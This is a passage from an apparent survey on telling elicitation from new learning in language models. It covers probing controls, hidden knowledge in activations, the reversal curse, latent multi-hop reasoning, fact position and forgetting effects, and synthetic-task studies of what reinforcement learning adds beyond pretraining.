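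Later papers questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they differ too much from real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it has only one label in the control task, so a probe that merely memorizes words does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Random labels may be easy to learn from hidden states that identify the word, so success on the control task may not be entirely due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.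 A probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule then does worse, even if it eventually becomes accurate.

The objection that a probe may learn the answers itself is weak for the biographies. Employers are assigned at random and the probe is tested on people outside its training set, so memorizing the employers of all 50,000 people it trains on would not help it predict anyone else's. The model pretrained on a single fixed biography per person also serves as a control. A probe of the same size, trained on the same kind of facts, gets about 2% from that model at the early points. Changing only the pretraining text raises this to almost 100%, so the additional information must come from the language model.

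Real data do not offer this protection, so researchers have to anticipate the shortcuts a probe might take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average margin was 0.263 for the Qwen model and 0.284 for the Llama model.

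### Knowledge in the activations that the answers don't show

In the biography experiments, probes and fine-tuned answers mostly agreed. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for disagreement between the two in Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' manufacturers. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess.

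They define knowledge of a fact by how well a method ranks possible answers:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

The researchers sampled 1,000 candidate answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They then compared a linear probe's ranking of the candidates with rankings based on the model's output. The output-based rankings used the probability of generating each answer, with and without a correction for length, and the probability of generating "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

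Unlike the probes for the biographies, this one takes the hidden state for a question together with a proposed answer and predicts whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, and removed any that overlapped with the test. For example, they dropped a training question if the person in it appeared as somebody's spouse in the test, because "A is married to B" and "B is married to A" are the same fact.

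The probe had the highest average K for every model and every relation. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them got three pairs right, asking Gemma whether each answer was true got five, and the probe got all eight.

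For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is surprising because the examples of correct answers used in training were the model's own first choices, which should, if anything, have taught the probe to prefer answers the model readily gives.

The practical benefit was smaller. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. When the researchers added correct answers where the samples had none, accuracy reached 32.0%. The probe often identified a correct answer that the model was very unlikely to generate.

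The probe only has to recognize the correct answer, which is easier than recalling it. The model has the same advantage when it is asked the "True" question, but the probe still did better. More important for elicitation, Gekhman and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on questions of the same kind, so the 40% gap is between a trained probe and prompting. Fine-tuning might have made some of the hidden facts extractable.

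They also could not check whether the facts were in the pretraining data. A model that has learned only an author's genre and nationality might represent the right name as more plausible than the others. This seems unlikely to explain everything, since the answers were hard to guess and there were many candidates, but it could explain some of the perfect rankings. Running the same test on planted facts, with some left out of the corpus, would show how often the probe wrongly indicates that a model has learned a fact.

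### Which way each method errs

Fine-tuned question answering tends to underestimate what a model has stored. It misses facts that pretraining did not link to the subject's name, and fine-tuning can itself cause failures. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a simplified model that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can teach it to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. High scores are much more reliable than low ones, provided that the answers are hard to guess and the fine-tuning data do not reveal them.

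Query-based probing also underestimates stored knowledge, since it misses the single fixed biographies almost as badly as fine-tuned question answering does. But it can overestimate what a model will output, because information in a hidden state does not always affect the output. For real facts, it can also overestimate what is stored if the probe has learned to make educated guesses. Controls and unrelated test questions reduce this error, but only invented facts come close to eliminating it.

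The two methods are therefore most useful together when a tester wants to explain a gain from fine-tuning. If a well-controlled probe finds the facts before fine-tuning, elicitation is the likely explanation, but the gain could still come from stored knowledge even if the probe finds nothing. For example, if further training on varied text let the model recall the employers in the single fixed biographies, a tester using both methods would probably mistake this for new learning.

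## Facts a model can recite but not use

All the questions and probes so far have been about attributes as the biographies state them, such as a birth date or an employer. A model that can supply these facts may still fail to use them in other ways, such as giving only the year of a birth date. In a companion paper on invented people, Allen-Zhu and Li tested four operations on stored facts: retrieval, classification, comparison and inverse search.

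### Answering directly and answering in steps

The model retrieved facts well when the question followed the order of the text. The biographies give dates in the American style ("October 2, 1996"), so the year always comes after the month and day. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's slides, a model that gave the full birth date correctly almost 100% of the time gave the year alone correctly only about 20% of the time. Order also mattered for questions about two attributes. When the biographies always named the employer before the city of work, the model got 98% right if it had to give the employer first and 5% if it had to give the city first. Shuffling the sentences in pretraining largely removed this gap between the two answer orders.

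For the classification and comparison tasks, the researchers used the model trained on five varied biographies of each person, because it could give nearly all the birth dates and 98% of the majors. As before, they fine-tuned it on questions about some people and tested it on others.

A typical classification question was "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked for the remainder after dividing it by 5. Comparison questions asked, for example, whose major was luckier or by how much. The model either answered directly or first wrote down the relevant attribute ("October. Yes"), a very short chain of thought.

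| Question (fine-tuning on 50,000 people) | Guessing | Direct answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later in the year? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Remainder of the major's score | 20% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference between the two majors' scores | 1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

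The slides give 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, for answering directly whether a month is even, but the paper reports higher figures, from 60% with 2,500 people in the fine-tuning data to 95% with 50,000. The model can learn to answer directly, but very inefficiently, considering that a dozen examples would cover every month. Questions about majors were harder. A larger model that had read about 5 million people and trained on questions about 2.5 million of them reached 70% accuracy when asked whose major was luckier, but only 1% when asked for the difference in luckiness.

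The model did much better when asked for the major's full score. It got 92% right directly, even though this question has 100 possible answers and the remainder question has only five. Each major has its own score, so the model only has to learn a new name for each major. In the remainder question, 20 majors share each answer, which seems to be what makes it difficult.

Including written steps in the training data did not substantially improve the direct answers, and neither did extra practice at retrieving the attributes. When the model wrote a step, its accuracy depended mostly on whether it wrote the right attribute. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data, it wrote the right month 91% of the time. Its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with the 95.5% (0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5) it would have reached by always classifying the right month correctly and guessing in the remaining cases.

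These difficulties concern facts stored in the model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing out the sum.

### From the attributes back to the name

In inverse search, the model gets a person's attributes and has to supply the name, as in "Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton?" Allen-Zhu and Li tried ten versions. The easiest lists all six attributes and asks only for the first name. Even then, accuracy on the half of the people used for testing was close to zero, including with larger models, varied biographies and inverse questions about the other half mixed into pretraining. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name, so the question no longer reversed the text.

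Berglund and colleagues reported the same failure with invented names in the same month, September 2023. They found that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid question. Anya may work for Meta, but "Who works for Meta?" has many other correct answers. The version with all six attributes avoids this problem, because the six together almost always identify one person.

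The failure follows from training a model to predict text from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on forward facts alone leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero, so the right name scores no higher than any wrong one.

Training a model to fill in hidden parts of a text can help it answer reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this worked only when the model had to predict the name itself during training, so a corpus can teach one direction of a fact without the other. Even when the model succeeded, linear probes and other measurements suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries.

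Written steps help with inverse search only if the model has learned a way to work backwards. For example, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bible texts on the internet print the numbers both before and after the verses, but the invented people have no such index.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

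GPT-4 had similar weaknesses with real facts in 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li report that it gave the birthdays of 99% of a sample of celebrities, but when asked whether they were born in an even month and allowed to reply only yes or no, it was right 50.7% of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that the same examples still caused errors in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7.

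Newer models are much better at combining facts without written steps. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions that chain well-known facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, they got 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four steps.

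Gemini scored 60% when the question was followed by filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and 46% without it. Allen-Zhu and Li had tried padding their small models' answers with dots and saw no effect. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that unreported reasoning inflated the score.

Reversed questions are still harder than direct ones, though the gap is now modest. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting the model reason first reduced the gap to 2 percentage points. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the association in both directions and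 have trouble only with recall.

Multiple choice may be too easy a test to support that conclusion. If a question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, a model that knows only the forward fact can answer by recalling where Oasis first played. Many of these facts may also appear on the internet in both directions, so a good score on reversed questions does not show that models can reverse a fact they have read in only one direction.

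Models still fail to combine facts when researchers plant the facts and know which combinations the model has read. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy. Their small models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that required two, such as when a person's friend was born. The researchers then added text to pretraining that combined two facts about some of the people. After fine-tuning on part of this group, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the rest of the group. Accuracy on people outside the group stayed at 1 to 2%, whichever of nine kinds of combined text the researchers added.

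The 76% may not reflect composition either. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. It might have stored the friend's birthday as another fact about the person.

Larger models also have trouble combining planted facts, but not always natural ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. Natural facts may be easier to use because they appear in many contexts in the training data. If so, tests with planted facts would underestimate what models can do. Greenblatt's results might also be partly due to the training data already containing the combined facts, although he chose the questions to make this unlikely.

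### Facts late in a document

The position of a fact in its document matters too. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on Wikipedia summaries of 2023 films, mixed with questions about most of the films, and tested them on questions about the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 40.9% of questions about a summary's first sentence, but 10.7% of those about the sixth sentence or later. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.3% and 22.8%.

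First sentences often contain simpler facts, such as who made the film. To test the effect of position alone, Saito and colleagues moved the same sentence to different places in the summary, and accuracy still fell when it came later. The models could reproduce the summaries almost perfectly when given the preceding text, so they had memorized the fact regardless of its position. Doubling the training time helped mainly when the sentence came first. Randomly replacing some of the input tokens during training worked much better, presumably because it made the earlier text a less reliable cue. With this method, moving the sentence reduced the largest model's accuracy by less than 2%.

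Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared staged training (biographies first, then questions) with mixed training. They presented the work at a Japanese conference in March 2026. Every biography listed the attributes in the order shown here. The scores are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, tested on people who did not appear in its training questions.

| Attribute | Staged training | Mixed training |
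|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Blood type comes last but has few possible values, which probably explains why the staged model did better on it than on the employer. Mixed training helped most with the middle attributes but did not remove the position effect. Saito and colleagues had also mixed questions with documents, but their models still did much worse on later sentences.

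When Zhang and colleagues gave the staged model only the sentence about a person's job instead of the full biography, its internal states were much closer to its states for the question about the job. The mismatch between biographies and questions therefore seems to depend more on the length of the preceding text than on the change from a statement to a question.

### How facts enter the model and how fine-tuning erases them

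A model may also not yet have learned a fact that is in its training corpus. *How do language models learn facts?* follows models with about 44 million parameters as they learn invented biographies. It tests whether they can complete sentences about people they have read about, in wordings they have not seen for those people. The models learn in three phases. They first learn how common each attribute value is. Their performance then plateaus, no better than that of an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual. They begin to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

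The plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model develops the attention patterns that link an attribute to the name earlier in the text. A new model given the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage showed no plateau.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may be part of the reason the celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiment. However, the model then learns about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off. A model stopped during the plateau would have read many of the biographies but learned almost no facts about individuals for fine-tuning to elicit.

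Fine-tuning the model on new people made its performance on the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. The drop was larger when there were more new people. With longer training, the model did learn about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced how much it eventually forgot about them but did not prevent the initial drop.

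Part of the difficulty is that the model already makes confident but wrong predictions about people it has never seen, and training has to correct these first. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations. Fine-tuning on people from the original corpus caused no such damage. When researchers use fine-tuning to test what a model knows, training examples that contain unfamiliar facts may therefore erase some of the knowledge under test.

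### Naming the operation

A model trained on several varied biographies of Anya can give her birth date when asked, but often fails when asked only for the year. It needs thousands of examples to learn to say whether the month is even without stating the month first, and it cannot name Anya when given the date. Whether the model "knows" her birth date depends on which of these tests the experimenter chooses.

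A ground-truth label must therefore name the operation as well as the fact. It should specify what the question provides, what the model has to produce and whether it may write intermediate steps. A label such as "Anya's birth date was in the corpus" is incomplete because it describes only the training data.

Whether a fine-tuning gain counts as elicitation or new learning can depend on how the labels are defined. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 95% when it answers directly whether someone was born in an even month. The birth dates were in the pretraining corpus, so a label based on the corpus would be elicitation. But the model could already retrieve the dates and still needed tens of thousands of examples to answer directly, so at least part of the gain looks like new learning. A similar gain when the model writes the month first is much closer to elicitation, because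 the model retrieves a stored fact and applies a simple rule. A diagnostic that classified the first gain as new learning and the second as elicitation could be right both times, but it would be marked wrong on the first under the corpus-based label.

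## Synthetic reasoning tasks: whether reinforcement learning adds skills absent from pretraining

Researchers can control which skills a corpus contains, as well as which facts. If a program generates every problem, researchers know which steps the model was trained on, in which combinations and at which stage. Several groups have used this to study what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model.

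### Why web-trained models leave the dispute open

Reinforcement learning greatly improves language models' scores in mathematics and programming. Sceptics think it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Their main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way beat their base models on the first attempt, but that the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. If the base model can solve the same problems with enough attempts, training seems to have made it more reliable without enabling it to solve new ones.

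Other researchers have reported gains from reinforcement learning that the base model could not match even with many attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to uncontrolled pretraining. The base model may already have had an ability that seems new after reinforcement learning, but the tests missed it.

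Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning puts little pressure on a model to learn new skills for a task on which its pass@k is already high. Whether reinforcement learning appears to add a skill also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, often 128 or 1,024.

### Arithmetic problems of known difficulty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems and their solutions. A program makes each problem by drawing a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then adds numbers and turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a group of schools or a film festival. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

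Here is one of their school problems, slightly shortened. Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. The number of elementary schools in Evervale equals its number of high schools plus the number of medical schools in Westhaven. Evervale has 22 schools in total. How many high schools does Evervale have?

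Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools. Then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2. The problem text doesn't include the rule that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model has to supply that step. A solution counts as correct only if every step is right, which excludes lucky guesses.

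Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model could solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, as the sceptics would expect. On harder problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 substantially, by as much as 42 percentage points. Pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in either stage of training. Training on problems with 7 to 10 operations or 17 to 20 helped much less, and the model's reward soon stopped rising. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the training problems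 must lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

This follows from the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most of the experiments in this section use. For each problem, the model writes several solutions. Training makes the solutions that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely. If all the solutions succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

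A model can improve on longer problems without learning a new skill. Suppose it gets each step right half the time. It would solve a 15-step problem about once in 33,000 attempts, so 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would solve the problem on about 21% of attempts, although it had only become better at steps it already knew. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) similarly warns that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to handle longer problems.

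### The amount of prior exposure

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the pretraining data for one of the settings. Pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, with 2 operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every difficulty.

When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model could not solve the harder ones after reinforcement learning. When they made up 1%, it could solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 percentage points. The model had learned to do long calculations from the zoo problems and needed only a basic familiarity with schools to apply that skill to school problems.

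One per cent of a corpus this size is still roughly 100 million tokens, and it isn't a fixed threshold. In a separate experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of difficulty. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's performance on them even when it used only zoo problems. These figures probably don't apply directly to web-trained models, whose training data mentions schools in many other contexts.

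Improvement also depended on the reinforcement learning data. When simple school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model barely improved on harder ones if school problems were 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data. When they were 10% of it, pass@128 on the harder problems rose by more than 76 points.

When the researchers varied the share of harder problems in pretraining, reinforcement learning added the most at an intermediate share. With 20% of pretraining problems near the top of the range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. A larger share produced a better final model but left less for reinforcement learning to add. A small gain can therefore mean that pretraining had already given the model almost all the skills it needed, or too few for it to make progress.

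Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared reinforcement learning with further next-token training on problems from the same difficulty range, using equal compute. Models did better on new problems with 11 to 14 operations when most of the compute went to next-token training, and on those with 15 to 20 when most of it went to reinforcement learning.

### Teaching the parts before the combination

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can know individual skills without being able to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on these solutions without the definitions. The model therefore had to remember what each function did.

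For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another reverses the string, so applying both gives "saehit". After teaching the model all 25 functions separately, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions required no additional skill, the model should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions (0.9²) and 73% of those with three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems, so better accuracy on single functions was not enough.

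Reinforcement learning on problems with two functions worked much better. Accuracy rose to 64% on new two-function problems. It also rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Rejection fine-tuning, which trained the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems, reached only 15% accuracy on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three.

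Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the types of mistakes the model made. On problems with three functions, its mistakes had mostly been leaving out a function or combining the functions incorrectly. After training, it no longer left any out, and most of its mistakes came from applying an individual function incorrectly. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in Yang Yue and colleagues' results. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a gain on the hard ones.

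The skill transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of functions, raised this to 35% without any Countdown problems. The same training did not help a model that had not learned basic Countdown.

Other studies have also found that training on separate skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but that models still usually failed when a problem required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on single data-structure operations, such as inserting an item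 into a list or deleting one, with training on sequences of operations. Training on sequences also improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations gave little or no benefit on sequences that mixed them.

Training on combinations also helps with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems.

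### A conflicting result and a possible explanation

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers from 0 to 10. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They fine-tuned the model on solutions that worked forwards, backwards or both, and then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems.

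| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on longer problems before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model fine-tuned on both methods quickly learned which one suited each type of problem. This is elicitation, since both methods came from the fine-tuning data. The models fine-tuned on only one method never learned the other. The backwards-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems whose answer was the starting number, but stayed near 12% on the other type.

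Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested combinations of problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five helped substantially if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without the chains of two, it had no effect, even though the model could solve the individual problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the ability to combine skills but does not create it, and acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results.

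The two experiments may be less contradictory than they seem. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with combinations of two functions, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three problems. A model that had never seen a chain might fail every attempt and receive no useful reward. Starting the second experiment with chains of two would test this explanation, although the difference in model size could also matter.

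In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that easy examples can make this kind of difference. In their task, a model receives all the links between neighbouring points on two separate chains, along with a starting point on one chain, and has to name the last point of that chain. It can write down intermediate points, but its reward depends only on the final answer.

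The proof concerns a transformer with a single simplified layer, trained on chains of n points. If a fixed share of the training examples start only a few steps from the end, the model learns to move reliably along the chain in a time that grows roughly with n², and it can also solve examples that start much further away. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

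The reason is that the reward gives an untrained model a much clearer signal on short examples than on long ones. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of jumping to the other chain at each step. It would stay on the right chain for three steps 73% of the time, but for 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. After a jump, it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward depends very little on whether its individual steps were good.

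The proof assumes that the model is already more likely to move forwards than backwards. It therefore shows how reinforcement learning can turn a weak tendency into a reliable procedure, but not how the tendency arises.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the prediction on arithmetic problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training only on problems at difficulty level 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. Training on levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and training on levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Hard examples alone were much less useful, but the result was far from the complete failure to learn in the theorem. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

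### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Yuan and colleagues controlled the individual functions but not Llama's pretraining, which almost certainly included computer code with one function inside another. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. In their experiment, they control the pretraining corpus and can check every step the model writes.

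The experiment uses an invented grammar with 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters. In one version, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd" and "s" can become "iq". The model can also contract a string back into its letter. It learned these rules in pretraining from long random sequences of expansions and contractions, each applying a single rule.

Reinforcement learning then required the model to contract a long string to the single letter it came from. Starting with "ndiq", it could write:

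ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model had a limit of 256 tokens. The ordinary solution fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one step too long at difficulty 2 and four steps too long at difficulty 5. Reinforcement learning used problems from difficulties 1 to 3 and rewarded the right final letter in the right format, whether or not the intermediate steps followed the rules.

The model began using two kinds of valid shortcut that were absent from pretraining. A *macro* contraction combines successive steps, such as going directly from "qiq" to "a". A *parallel* contraction performs independent steps at once, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs". The model first became better at ordinary contractions. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. By the end, the model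 was mostly reusing macros it had discovered earlier in training.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 test problems at difficulties 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. With a higher token limit, the original model might have solved some of them by ordinary steps. However, it also failed on 6 of the 16 problems at difficulty 1, where the ordinary solution fit within the limit.

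Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. Suppose the model writes G solutions to a problem and n of them succeed. If a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successful solutions and k⁻ of the failed ones, GRPO makes it more or less likely according to the sign of

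k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

For example, suppose two of four solutions succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and trains the model to copy the whole successful solution, including the invalid step.

The shortcuts depended on how contractions were arranged in the pretraining corpus. As with the biographies, knowing what the corpus contained was not enough to predict what later training could do with it. When the researchers made contractions more common, the contractions also tended to occur one after another, and reinforcement learning produced more shortcuts and produced them earlier. In a control corpus, contractions were just as common but less likely to follow each other, and the model developed few shortcuts,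 much like a model pretrained on fewer contractions.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logical expressions. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model to simplify one operation at a time. They then used reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens. The model solved 27 of 40 problems whose ordinary solution was one step too long for this limit, and 4 of 40 whose solution was four steps too long. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts.

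Some of the model's shortcuts worked as general rules. An exclusive "or" between a statement and itself is always false, so "A or (B exclusive-or B)" simplifies to A. Training never required this shortcut, but the model used it correctly in 7 of the 9 test problems where it applied. It never used another textbook rule, that "(A and B) or A" simplifies to A, in 11 opportunities. If the model had been recalling textbook logic from pretraining, it probably would have used this rule too. The shortcuts it did learn all removed a part with a constant value, so its ability to generalize was limited.

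### Whether recombination counts as new learning

Both sides of the dispute can claim support from these experiments. Reinforcement learning made models solve problems that they practically could not solve before, but it always built on earlier training. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a new combination of known steps is a new skill.

One view is that reinforcement learning does not add skills absent from pretraining. When models had never encountered school problems or basic Countdown, reinforcement learning on other tasks or on a mixture of tasks did not make up for this. The method can also reinforce only solutions that the model produces. On this view, the model could already produce the solution to a difficulty 5 problem but was extremely unlikely to do so.

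The other answer is that this standard for new learning is impossible to meet. Every string has some probability, so even learning to prove an unproved theorem would count as elicitation. Yuan and colleagues point out that psychologists count a combination of known skills as a new skill in people. Their model could at first apply each function but not two in a row. After practising some pairs, it could combine functions it had never seen together, so it had evidently learned something beyond the separate functions.

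The second answer seems better for describing what the model can do, because the ability to combine steps was missing from its behaviour and practice with the steps alone did not produce it. The first may be more useful for judging what other people could do with the model. Training it required suitable problems and a way to check the final answers, but no solutions to combined problems, so someone who did not know how to solve the problems could still have trained it.

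As with facts, the ground-truth label has to specify which operations the model can and cannot perform. An accurate label for Yuan and colleagues' model before reinforcement learning would be "knows each function but cannot reliably combine them".

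## Removing a domain from the pretraining corpus

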